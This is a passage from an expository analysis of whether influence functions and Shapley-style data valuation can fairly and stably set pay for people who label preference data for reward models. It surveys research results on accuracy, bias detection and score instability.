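The simplest shortcut ignores curvature and takes the dot product of the two gradients. Some methods add up these products over the course of training, as Wang and colleagues do in their single-run version of the Shapley value. The dot product treats all changes to the weights as equally easy, although the loss rises much more steeply in some directions than in others. Following the training path also introduces errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that these depend on the learning rate and the length of training, and develops a version of the method for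 AdamW, a common training algorithm, to remove another large error.

Another family of methods, K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC, approximates the curvature of each layer of the network separately and leaves out interactions between layers. These methods also need damping, a constant added to the curvature so that the inverse exists, as in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

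*DataInf* (2023) inverts each training example's contribution to the curvature and then averages the results, whereas the correct procedure averages first and then inverts. DataInf's order requires only dot products between gradients and is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, but it gives a different answer. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is 0.67. DataInf suits models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

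It is still unclear which estimation method is best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A vendor choosing a pay formula could exploit the disagreement between methods in the same way.

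### Finding biased preference judgements

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models, which are trained on the kind of data that annotators produce. They combined DataInf with a compression step that reduces each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. For 100,000 judgements, compression took 11 hours and computing the scores took 92 seconds.

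They first tested whether the scores could find biased labels. They drew 15,000 judgements from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and made two versions with biased labels. In one, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In the other, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flattered or agreed with the user more. They then trained a reward model on each version, starting from the open-weight model Llama-3-8B, and estimated each judgement's effect on the validation loss.

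They chose the validation judgements to expose the bias. For length, they used 2,629 judgements in which people had preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they used 171 in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one. The table shows how well each method distinguished reversed labels from untouched ones, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing would give 0.5.

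| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's indecision between the two responses (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation data (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms. But to catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the method had to flag a third of the untouched ones too. With 15,000 judgements, that is about 790 correct alarms and 4,700 false ones, or six false alarms for every correct one. For sycophancy, there are about fifteen false alarms for every correct one. Some of the untouched labels were wrong to begin with, so some of the alarms counted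 as false were correct.

The results also depended on the validation set. When Min and colleagues switched to judgements in which people had preferred the longer response, the figure for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, so the reversed labels tended to look helpful. With validation judgements from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the figure was 0.620. A small validation set was enough, however, since using more than 50 to 100 judgements made little difference.

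They then tried the method on the original labels. Four people, two of them from the research team, reread the 100 judgements that looked most harmful and 100 random ones, without seeing the recorded choices. They disagreed with 47 of the harmful-looking labels and 13 of the random ones in the length test, and with 55 and 33 in the sycophancy test. So the method finds real errors, although the readers agreed with 38 of the 100 labels that looked most harmful in the length test.

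Correcting labels in this way shifted the reward model's preferences more than it improved the model overall. In the length experiment, Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels with the most harmful scores and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on judgements that favoured the shorter response and fell from 45% to 38% on those that favoured the longer one. Weighted by set size, overall accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, still no better than chance.

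In a second experiment, they simulated a non-expert learning from an expert. HelpSteer2 includes human ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each simulated annotator prefers the response with the higher weighted total of these ratings. Alice, the expert, labels 432 pairs of responses and counts verbosity against a response. Bob, the non-expert, labels 8,218 pairs, counts verbosity in a response's favour, and agrees with Alice about 73% of the time. They trained a reward model on Bob's labels, scored each label by its effect on the model's loss on Alice's labels, and split Bob's labels into a more helpful and a more harmful half. They then used a simple classifier to find the weights that best separated the two halves, and gave those weights to Bob.

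This raised Bob's agreement with Alice by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. The two distance-based methods from the table made both worse. No real annotators took part, and the simulation assumes that Alice and Bob see the same strengths and weaknesses in every response. Even so, feedback like this could help with annotators' common complaint that vendors reject their work without giving a reason.

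### How close the estimates come to retraining

Early tests on neural networks were discouraging. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimates with the results of retraining without each example. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the examples in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation for a tiny network was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it. For one test image of a handwritten digit, it was 0.87 with a small network and 0.22 with a 50-layer one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15. Retraining was itself unreliable at that scale, because a little extra training on the full dataset could change the loss on a test image more than removing one photograph would.

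Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three causes. A neural network's loss has many low points, so retraining from scratch can end in a different one. Training usually stops before the model reaches a low point. Damping keeps the estimate close to the existing weights. On five digit-recognition networks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The estimates agreed much better, at 0.52 to 0.99, with the result of raising the trained model's loss on one example while holding its other predictions steady.

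Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets its scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of retraining. These scores are useful for studying a model, but the case for paying by value depends on what the developer would have had without the annotator's work.

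Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the estimates performed poorly on these models in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences relevant to a particular fact or grammatical rule. For facts and rules that the model learned only with those sentences, they measured what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the relevant set. The share reached 86% for one grammatical rule, but at most 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest of the three shortcuts they tested. A sentence can help a model learn a fact without stating it, so the low figures don't prove that the scores were wrong. The researchers still warn that misidentifying the responsible data could lead to "unfair compensation".

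An exact calculation does much better. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the starting weights and data order, then work backwards through every training step to find how each example affected the result. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, leaving out a random 1% of the data each time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while two established shortcuts, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. So the shortcuts were a large part of the problem. The predictions get worse as more data is left out, which matters if one annotator supplied much of the dataset.

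For each quantity measured, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is a lot for researchers who want to explain many separate outputs, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many at once. Calculating workers' pay requires only one quantity, the loss over the whole validation set, so it should take about as much compute as a few extra training runs.

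The method has trouble with long training runs, however. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. After a fix for this overflow, correlations with retraining results were only about 0.2, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99, while those for a simple dot product of gradients stayed near zero. Even the accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated across runs at 0.09 or less. Reward models usually need only a short fine-tuning run, which is closer to Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment,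 but neither team tested preference judgements.

### Spotting bad labels and pricing good ones

It is easier to find bad labels than to put a price on good ones, because bad labels have larger gradients. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a judgement's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the model is 95% sure that people prefer response A, this factor is 0.05 for an annotator who chooses A and 0.95 for one who chooses B, so a mistaken choice of B has a gradient 19 times as large as a correct choice of A. Annotators who reliably make the expected choice will have scores near zero, even though the model learned to predict those choices from judgements like theirs.

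Pay would depend on small differences among these middling scores, where the estimates are least reliable. In one of the small networks that Basu and colleagues tested, the estimates matched retraining well for the 100 most influential examples but much less well for 100 examples around the 30th percentile. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the estimates from EK-FAC and TRAK before plotting them, because they were not of the right order of magnitude. Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, which stops a few large ones from dominating but discards information needed to set a wage. Influence scores are therefore better suited to choosing which judgements a reviewer should reread than to setting pay.

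Even accurate scores for single examples can badly misprice a whole body of work. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data, worked examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, but they were similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, and their average score was close to zero. When the researchers deleted the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. Some of that effect may be because the test problems had the same format as the worked examples. Still, if the people who wrote those examples had been paid by the sum of their influence scores, they would have earned almost nothing for the data that mattered most to the model's performance.

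## What counts as value in a judgement about preferences

A developer can't check preference judgements against an independent result, the way it can check skin-cancer labels against biopsies. If two annotators disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder, no later measurement will prove either wrong. To score their judgements, the developer must first decide which letter the model should prefer, usually by asking other annotators or using another reward model.

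Some preference data is harder to value than the rest. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets to train reward models. They estimate that about three-quarters of the pairs are objective, mostly concerning facts, code or mathematics. In the other quarter, the better answer may depend on tone, level of detail or how much caution the reader wants.

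### Judging judgements by other judgements

When utility is accuracy on held-out judgements, an annotator's score measures how much her choices help to predict other people's choices. This is circular, because the only evidence that her judgements are good is that they agree with other judgements, whose quality nobody has established. If everyone in the pool is biased towards flattery, a judgement in favour of flattery will score well. Min and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they switched validation sets and labels that had looked harmful began to look helpful. Annotators who supply the held-out judgements get no score, because they add nothing to the training data, so the developer has to pay them in some other way.

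Even careful people often disagree with the test labels. When Liu and colleagues relabelled pairs that already had human-verified choices, people working without AI tools matched the verified choice on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, even though the project discarded pairs when an annotator could not tell which response was better.

Recording a single winner per prompt also hides other answers that people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. Malaysia's year of independence, for instance, could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks, because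 participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptances at that rate would have produced about the same result, 80%. But it shows that an annotator could lose points for choosing a response that most raters would have accepted.

A reward model is a convenient substitute for held-out judgements because it can grade any new response, but its scores reflect the base model its developer started with as well as the judgements it learned from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of open-weight models. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom"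 and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love". The ten models showed a similar split on 54 such prompts. These tests used one-word answers, so the effect on longer responses may differ. Still, an annotator's score could depend partly on which base model the developer chose for the reward model used in scoring.

### Nine sources valued with nine training runs

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues at Criteo, an advertising-technology company, and Inria, France's national computer science institute, have found a way to compute Shapley values for preference data with far fewer training runs. Their paper, *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, first posted in December 2025, uses direct alignment algorithms. These adjust the language model without a reward model, making it more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected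 one.

The method relies on an additive identity. Suppose the developer trains on several sources of preference data one after another. The loss in these algorithms depends only on how far each stage moves the model from where that stage began, so the best move for a given source is the same wherever training starts. Tamine and colleagues prove that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, the moves add up and their order does not matter:

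score of response y after training on the sources in S = log π₀(y) + Σ_{i in S} [log π_i(y) − log π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of giving the complete response y, and π_i(y) is that probability after training on source i alone. The score equals the log-probability of y in a model trained on all the sources in S, plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. The constant cancels when the developer compares two responses.

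Suppose the base model favours response A over B by 1 unit of log-probability. Training on source 1 alone moves the balance 0.6 units towards B, and training on source 2 alone moves it 0.7. Training on both puts B ahead by 0.3. If B is the better response, neither source improves the model's choice alone but the two together do, so the Shapley value splits the gain equally between them. The developer needs only the two single-source models to calculate this split. For nine sources, the identity reduces the number of training runs from the usual 511 to nine.

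Real training stops short of an exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the identity on four small base models (SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5). They trained each model on groups of three, six and nine sources, in three orders. On 512 held-out examples, they measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred response and compared this with the figure from the identity. They also repeated one order three times with different random seeds to measure retraining noise. Changing the order or using the identity never caused a discrepancy of more than twice that noise. The checks did not measure how much the resulting Shapley values would vary.

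Each base model wrote 16 short responses to every held-out prompt. For each of the 512 combinations of sources, including the empty one, the identity was used to pick the highest-scoring response, which a reward model then graded. The average grade was the combination's utility, which was used to value the sources. This was done with three reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM. The values were broadly consistent across them, and sources with a large positive value under one tended to have positive values under the others. Several sources were worth almost nothing. Under UltraRM, two collections of chat prompts, ShareGPT and UltraChat, had values clearly different from the rest.

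### What the nine values measure

GPT-4, not human annotators, made all the judgements in this study. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the source of the data, used GPT-4 to score four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tamine and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the preferred and rejected ones, and divided the data into nine sources by where their prompts came from. Because the same AI labelled every source, the values reflect differences in the prompts, the responses and the amount of data, and cannot show whose judgement was better.

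The yardsticks are not independent of the data either. Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on UltraFeedback and other datasets, so it had probably seen the prompts that Tamine and colleagues held out. UltraFeedback is also one of the eight datasets in Preference 700K, which *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes. By the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), it supplies 340,025 of about 796,000 pairs, or 43%. Liu and colleagues used Preference 700K in building Skywork-Reward-V2. A model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists Preference 700K as the training data for a version of GRM. The GRM yardstick probably started from that version, since Hugging Face's *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* describes a larger model in the series that started from an earlier version in the same way.

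All three reward models therefore probably learned partly from the GPT-4 labels whose value they helped measure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Tamine and colleagues stress that a source's value depends on the chosen utility.

Training on one source after another also changes how copied work is valued. In the example with responses A and B, a second copy of source 1 would move the balance by another 0.6 units, for a total of 1.2, and the model would switch to B. Ordinary training pools all the data, and two identical copies have the same optimum as one, so the model would stay with A. A copied source could therefore earn credit for an improvement that ordinary training would not produce. Tamine and colleagues compared the two ways of training on their smallest model and found that the results had opposite preferences on only 1.3% to 3.0% of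 held-out pairs. But their sources contained different prompts, so this finding offers little reassurance for projects in which several annotators label the same prompts.

No one has shown that the identity works at the scale of a payroll either. A thousand annotators would require a thousand training runs, many on very little data, and a thousand small errors could add up even though nine did not.

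### An honest annotator in the minority

Suppose ten honest, careful annotators compare a short and a long answer to each of many prompts. Seven always prefer the short answer and three always prefer the long one. The model's users are divided in the same proportions. The developer trains one reward model, which learns to prefer whichever length most of its training judgements favour and picks at random if they are tied. Tested on held-out judgements from randomly chosen users, it scores 70% if it prefers short answers, 30% if it prefers long ones and 50% if it picks at random.

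The Shapley value divides the 20 points above guessing among the annotators, giving 5.5 to each who prefers short answers and −6.2 to each of the three who prefer long ones. If one of those three had clicked at random instead, her value would have been zero on average, because her clicks would have favoured neither length. So by this measure an annotator who honestly disagrees with the majority scores lower than one who doesn't read the answers, and an annotator who noticed this could raise her score by guessing what the majority wants.

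The votes on a single prompt can't show whether a dissenter is careless or has different tastes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that with three annotators per post it can't distinguish real differences in standards from noise. If 30% of people prefer long answers, the votes on one prompt look the same as if everyone preferred short answers but erred 30% of the time. A developer that tracks the same people across many prompts has a better chance of telling the two apart, because only honest dissenters disagree consistently.

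Dissenting judgements can also be useful when the developer measures something other than agreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement between annotators. Training on every rating reduced the model's toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote, and training only on items with full agreement worked worst. Keeping every rating also leaves more data to train on, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, an annotator who alone finds a response offensive could have negative value if the utility is agreement with the majority and positive value if it is low toxicity.

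*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. By that comparison, the people whose judgements form the test set are the survey's sample, and whoever recruits them strongly influences everyone else's pay.

### Rare, reused and replaced judgements

Some judgements matter only in rare situations. Suppose a user hints at suicide, the AI tells them how much of a drug is dangerous, and a nurse marks that response down. If one conversation in 100,000 is like this, a random test set of 1,000 judgements has about a 1% chance of including one, so the nurse's judgement will almost always score close to zero. Yet a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 100 such conversations daily.

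The developer can add such cases to the test set, but then her score depends on how many it adds. If one test case in 1,000 concerns suicide, getting it right is worth 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If 50 do, getting them all right is worth 5 points. To justify a particular number, the developer would have to decide how many ordinary mistakes are as bad as one dangerous answer. Her score would also usually be lower if the model had learned the same thing from other safety judgements.

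Rubrics are also hard to value because how often a developer uses a criterion is a poor guide to how much it contributes. A developer may apply a criterion in thousands of training steps, but the model learns nothing from it if no response meets it or if every response does, as with the lawyer's rubric for a task the model already handled perfectly.

To measure what a criterion was worth, the developer would have to repeat the training without it. Deleting it from the records afterwards would not be enough, because the model wrote its own responses during training and would have written different ones without the criterion. Rubrics can also make the evaluation circular. If the utility is the average score on the same rubrics that guided training, an expert who asks for something easy to learn, such as headings, will seem to have contributed a great deal. A fairer test would use criteria that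 other experts wrote for the same task.

AI feedback can depend on human judgements even when it replaces them in the training data. In the first stage of their project, Liu and colleagues trained their reward model on labels from AI models. For each pair, the AI models saw up to eight similar pairs with human-verified choices as examples. Selecting relevant examples raised the AI labels' agreement with verified choices from 87% to 93% on objective pairs and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones. Liu and colleagues also used the human judgements to test the reward model, but did not include them in its training data. If a developer valued an annotator's work by removing her judgements from the training data, its value would be zero because there would be nothing to remove. Yet Liu and colleagues report that fully automatic labelling did not give satisfactory results. To credit her properly,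 the developer would have to redo the AI labelling without her examples and then retrain the reward model.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. These labels helped the team select 26 million training pairs, but their flat price, an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, had little to do with how much training data they affected.

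The measured value of an annotator's work also depends on when it is calculated. Suppose that, in the example with ten annotators, the developer later buys AI labels identical to those of one annotator who prefers short answers. Her Shapley value falls from 5.5 to about 4.5 points, although her work has not changed. A contract that paid by value would have to set a valuation date, or let pay for finished work keep falling as cheaper substitutes appear.

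### Pricing a judgement, a person, a batch or a source

The developer must also decide what counts as one contributor. In the example with ten annotators, this choice can turn a penalty into a payment even though their judgements stay the same. When the annotators are valued individually, the three who prefer long answers get −6.2 points each. If the developer values two firms, one employing those three and the other the seven who prefer short answers, the firms' Shapley values are −10 and 30 points. An equal split within each firm gives the three −3.3 points each and the seven 4.3 each. If the developer instead values two mixed batches of five, each with a majority who prefer short answers, each batch is worth 10 points, and an equal split gives all ten annotators 2 points each.

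Scoring single judgements lets annotators see which of their judgements the developer considers harmful and dispute them. But a single judgement usually has a tiny effect, and adding up such effects can give the wrong value for a whole body of work, as it did for the arithmetic examples that Lee and colleagues deleted. Valuing each person's data as a whole fits how payrolls work and measures the combined effect of that person's judgements. This method is hardest on newcomers, because a few dozen judgements may be too few to measure.

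In a large batch, random errors tend to cancel out, and nobody has to be singled out for unusual tastes. But each annotator's effort has little effect on her own pay, so a careless annotator can be paid for the careful ones' work. Source-level values, like the nine that Tamine and colleagues computed, take the fewest training runs. They could help a developer decide how much to pay a vendor, but the vendor would still need a rule for dividing the money among its annotators.

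### Ways to make the yardstick fairer

A developer can use several utility functions instead of relying on a single definition of good behaviour. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, use the fact that semivalues are linear in the utility. So if an annotator's value is 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, her value is 4 for an equal mixture and 5.2 for a mixture that is 80% helpfulness. The developer can give her a separate score for each criterion and publish the weights, but it still has to choose those weights because her pay must be a single amount. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine how the choice of utility can favour a particular group of contributors.

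Another proposal is to test the model separately on each group's held-out judgements. The table shows the effect this would have on the ten annotators, in points of accuracy.

| How the developer measures utility | Each of the seven who prefer short answers | Each of the three who prefer long answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, tested on randomly chosen users | 5.5 | −6.2 |
| One reward model, tested only on users who prefer short answers | 13.8 | −15.6 |
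| One reward model, tested only on users who prefer long answers | −13.8 | 15.6 |
| One reward model, average accuracy across the two groups | 0 | 0 |
| A reward model for each group, tested on that group and weighted by its size | 5 | 5 |

Separate test sets alone do not solve the problem, because if both groups count equally, a single reward model gains as much with one group as it loses with the other, and nobody's data has any value. The minority's judgements become useful once the developer trains a model that can treat the groups differently. Each person's data then has a value of 5 points, and the total rises from 20 to 50 because the model serves all its users well.

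*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes methods that group annotators by demographics or past choices and fit a reward function to each group. Small groups may not have enough data, while large ones can hide disagreements among their members. If pay depends on the grouping, annotators have reason to care which group the developer puts them in. The developer still has to decide which groups should count, and can't do so by predictability alone, since a group of people who like insults would also be easy to predict.

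Where several answers are acceptable, the developer could also stop penalising people for choosing among them. It could collect approvals, as Chua and colleagues did, and count a prediction as correct if the predicted response is one that most raters accept. This would protect an annotator who answers 1963 where most would answer 1957, if most raters accept both.

The most direct way to avoid this circularity is to agree on values in advance. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators a list of desired qualities and a guideline for each pair, which AI models had drafted and people then checked and edited. The developer can then check a judgement against a written standard, and an annotator can cite the guideline when she contests a low score. But she is paid for applying someone else's values correctly rather than for reporting her own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their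 approach may miss minority preferences. Guidelines therefore work better for a developer that already knows how it wants the model to behave than for one that hires annotators to find out what people want.

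## Whether the scores are stable enough to set pay

Recalculating an annotator's contribution score, unlike recalculating her hourly wage, can give a different figure even when her judgements have not changed. The score can change if the developer chooses another utility function, cleans or filters the data differently before training, or retrains the model with different random choices. It can also change if other people join or leave the pool of contributors. Some of these changes are reasonable. For example, a developer that starts to care more about safety should value safety judgements more highly. But an annotator whose income depends on the score needs to know how far it can move for reasons that have nothing to do with her work.

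### Measures that agree about models but not about pay

Suppose A and B supply data for a model that predicts how readers will rate a response out of 100. The developer measures the model's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of its average squared error. The RMSE is 10 with no data, 2 with A's data, 6 with B's and 2 with both. B reduces the error by 4 if he comes first and by nothing if he comes after A, so his Shapley value is 2, or 25% of the total reduction of 8.

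If the developer skips the square root, the four errors become 100, 4, 36 and 4. B now reduces the error by 64 if he comes first and by nothing if he comes second, so his value is 32 out of 96, or 33%. He would get $400 of a $1,200 budget instead of $300. Yet both measures rank all models in the same order, so a developer choosing between models would pick the same one with either. The logarithm of the RMSE also keeps that order, but it would give B 16%, or about $190. Other ways of stretching or squeezing the scale could put B's share anywhere between 0% and 50%.

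Measures that reward different things can reverse much of the order of the contributors. Tamine and colleagues valued the data in eight public datasets by accuracy, and then again by F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that it finds. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of data points keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on the Breast dataset, −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit, where nearly three-quarters of the pairs swapped. Sampling error does not explain this, because five repeated estimates gave almost the same correlations. Rankings by Banzhaf values changed less on seven of the datasets, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99, but on the eighth the correlation was only 0.40, compared with 0.67 for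 Shapley.

None of these datasets contains preference judgements. A developer training a reward model would not have to choose between accuracy and F1, because the order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary and neither is the "positive" one. They would still have to choose between other metrics, such as accuracy and loss. The closest evidence for preference data is the broad agreement among the three reward models that graded the nine UltraFeedback sources, but those models had probably been trained on some of the same labels.

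### Groups too small to train on

The Shapley formula needs a score for every group of contributors, including groups of one or two, although no developer would train a model on so little data. Somebody has to decide what score to give those groups. Diehl and Wilson, who call semivalues "arbitrary and gameable", give the example of an analyst who fits a standard regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the method has no unique answer. The analyst could switch to a related method that does work, or treat groups that small as having no model. Both choices are defensible, and the model trained on all 1,000 records is the same under both.

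But it can affect pay. In the earlier example, Amina and Ben together gained 17 points of accuracy, and their Shapley values were 9.5 and 7.5. Suppose the developer decides that one person's judgements are too few to train on and gives every one-person group a gain of zero. Whoever is added second now contributes all 17 points, so each has a Shapley value of 8.5. At $100 a point, Amina loses $100 to Ben because of how the developer scored models that nobody would have built. The developer may not even have chosen this rule consciously. Diehl and Wilson found that OpenDataVal, a data valuation package, ignores groups of fewer than five data points by default.

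They use the term "ambiguity set" for a collection of utility functions that fit the same task equally well but may value the data differently. They tested three:

- **Small groups.** The developer counts any group below a minimum size as untrained, and the minimum can be anything up to 10% of the dataset.
- **Scale of the error.** The developer uses either mean squared error or its square root, as in the example of A and B.
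- **Cost of false alarms.** The developer subtracts a penalty for false positives from the rate of true positives. The penalty weight can be anything from 1 to 1.5, and they tried 100 settings within a slightly different parametrisation of this range.

The data came from three classification and two regression tasks, chosen with a preference for medical and social outcomes. The researchers used simple models, logistic and ridge regression, and changed one choice at a time. They recorded each data point's best and worst result on three measures: payout (scaled to average 1), rank, and whether the point would survive a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10%.

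On the credit dataset, changing only how small groups were handled could move the median data point's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some payouts by as much as 15 times. If the average contributor earned $500, those changes would be $2,500 and $7,500. The Shapley value is so sensitive to this choice because it gives every group size the same total weight, and the first few data points usually make the largest difference to a model. The median point's rank also moved substantially. Across all the datasets and ambiguity sets, between 2% and 5% of points were in the bottom 10% under some choices but not others. If annotators' scores varied like those of these data points and a vendor dropped the lowest 100 out of 1,000 annotators, the jobs of 20 to 50 people would depend on such a choice.

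These figures compare the best case with the worst, so a typical change of rule would have a smaller effect. They also concern single rows of data, again with no preference judgements among them, and some of the swings, but not all, would cancel out over an annotator's thousands of judgements. Diehl and Wilson drew 100 random groups, each with a tenth of a dataset, and found that a change of utility could still raise a whole group's payout, with some members' gains not offset by others' losses.

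### Data preparation

Developers rarely train on raw data. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, tested how much routine preparation affects the scores. They took nine complete data tables, deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries, and repaired the gaps in 12 ways, such as dropping incomplete rows, dropping incomplete columns or filling each gap with the column's average. They then valued the data with leave-one-out, Banzhaf and two approximations of the Shapley value. The choice of repair method changed the rankings under all four valuation methods.

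In one case, a survey about contraception, Naggita and LaChance compared Shapley rankings after dropping incomplete columns with rankings after predicting the missing entries from the other columns. The Kendall correlation was 0.32, which means that about a third of the pairs changed order. Some of this change is legitimate, because a model that loses whole columns has different information to learn from. Some probably comes from estimating Shapley values by random sampling. They describe the changes in rank as statistically significant, but their test shows only that two rankings are related, not that they differ. Still, a disagreement this large makes it hard to justify setting pay precisely from the scores.

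They also found that data the model needs can get low scores. In a set of handwritten digits, each digit made up about a tenth of the images. After they removed the 20% of images with the lowest Shapley scores, the digit 5 made up only 0.2% of what remained and the digit 4 only 3.3%. People paid by these scores for supplying 5s would have earned very little, although a model trained without 5s can't learn to read them. In a dataset on German borrowers, removing low-valued records tended to reduce the share of women under both Shapley approximations. In the contraception survey, women with many children often had lower values. The pattern varied with the dataset and the method, so an annotator could not predict whether it would affect her.

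Preparing preference data involves different steps but just as many choices. Developers remove near-duplicates, shorten long responses and discard judgements marked as ties. If two annotators submit the same judgement and the developer's software deletes the second copy before valuation, the first annotator gets all the credit that the Shapley value would have split between them. Naggita and LaChance studied only missing entries in tables, so the size of such effects on preference data is unknown.

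### The other people in the pool

In earlier examples, an annotator's Shapley value fell when the developer hired people who agreed with her or bought AI labels identical to hers. Those drops could be defended as ordinary competition, but it is harder to defend an annotator losing pay to people whose data is useless. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a dataset cut the total Shapley value of the original data by more than 25%, because the noise received positive values. The Banzhaf values of the original data did not change.

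The difference again comes from small groups. When a group contains only a few examples, even a very dissimilar one can be among the nearest and affect the prediction. The Shapley value gives such groups a lot of weight, while the Banzhaf value gives almost all its weight to groups with about half the contributors, where closer examples keep the dissimilar ones from being among the nearest.

Values can also change when the data pool changes, even if its quality stays the same. *Eigen-Value* (2025) measures how much image rankings fluctuate when researchers slightly resample the training data. When its proposed method was combined with an existing one, rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.77. That is consistent enough to help find poor images, but many contributors would still change rank from run to run.

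### Training the same model twice

Neural networks start from random weights and usually see their training data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Wang and Jia measured how much this changes data values. They trained a network on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset in five runs with different random seeds, and compared the values of 20 photographs, five of which had wrong labels. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. With leave-one-out and Shapley, a photograph's rank in one run gave almost no indication of its rank in the next.

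The same was true of the wider dataset. Fewer than 10% of the photographs in the top half stayed there in all five runs under leave-one-out or Shapley. With random rankings, about 6% would have stayed.

Influence scores also vary between training runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. An image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Lee and colleagues' exact scores for blocks of text, described earlier, had almost no correlation between runs with different seeds.

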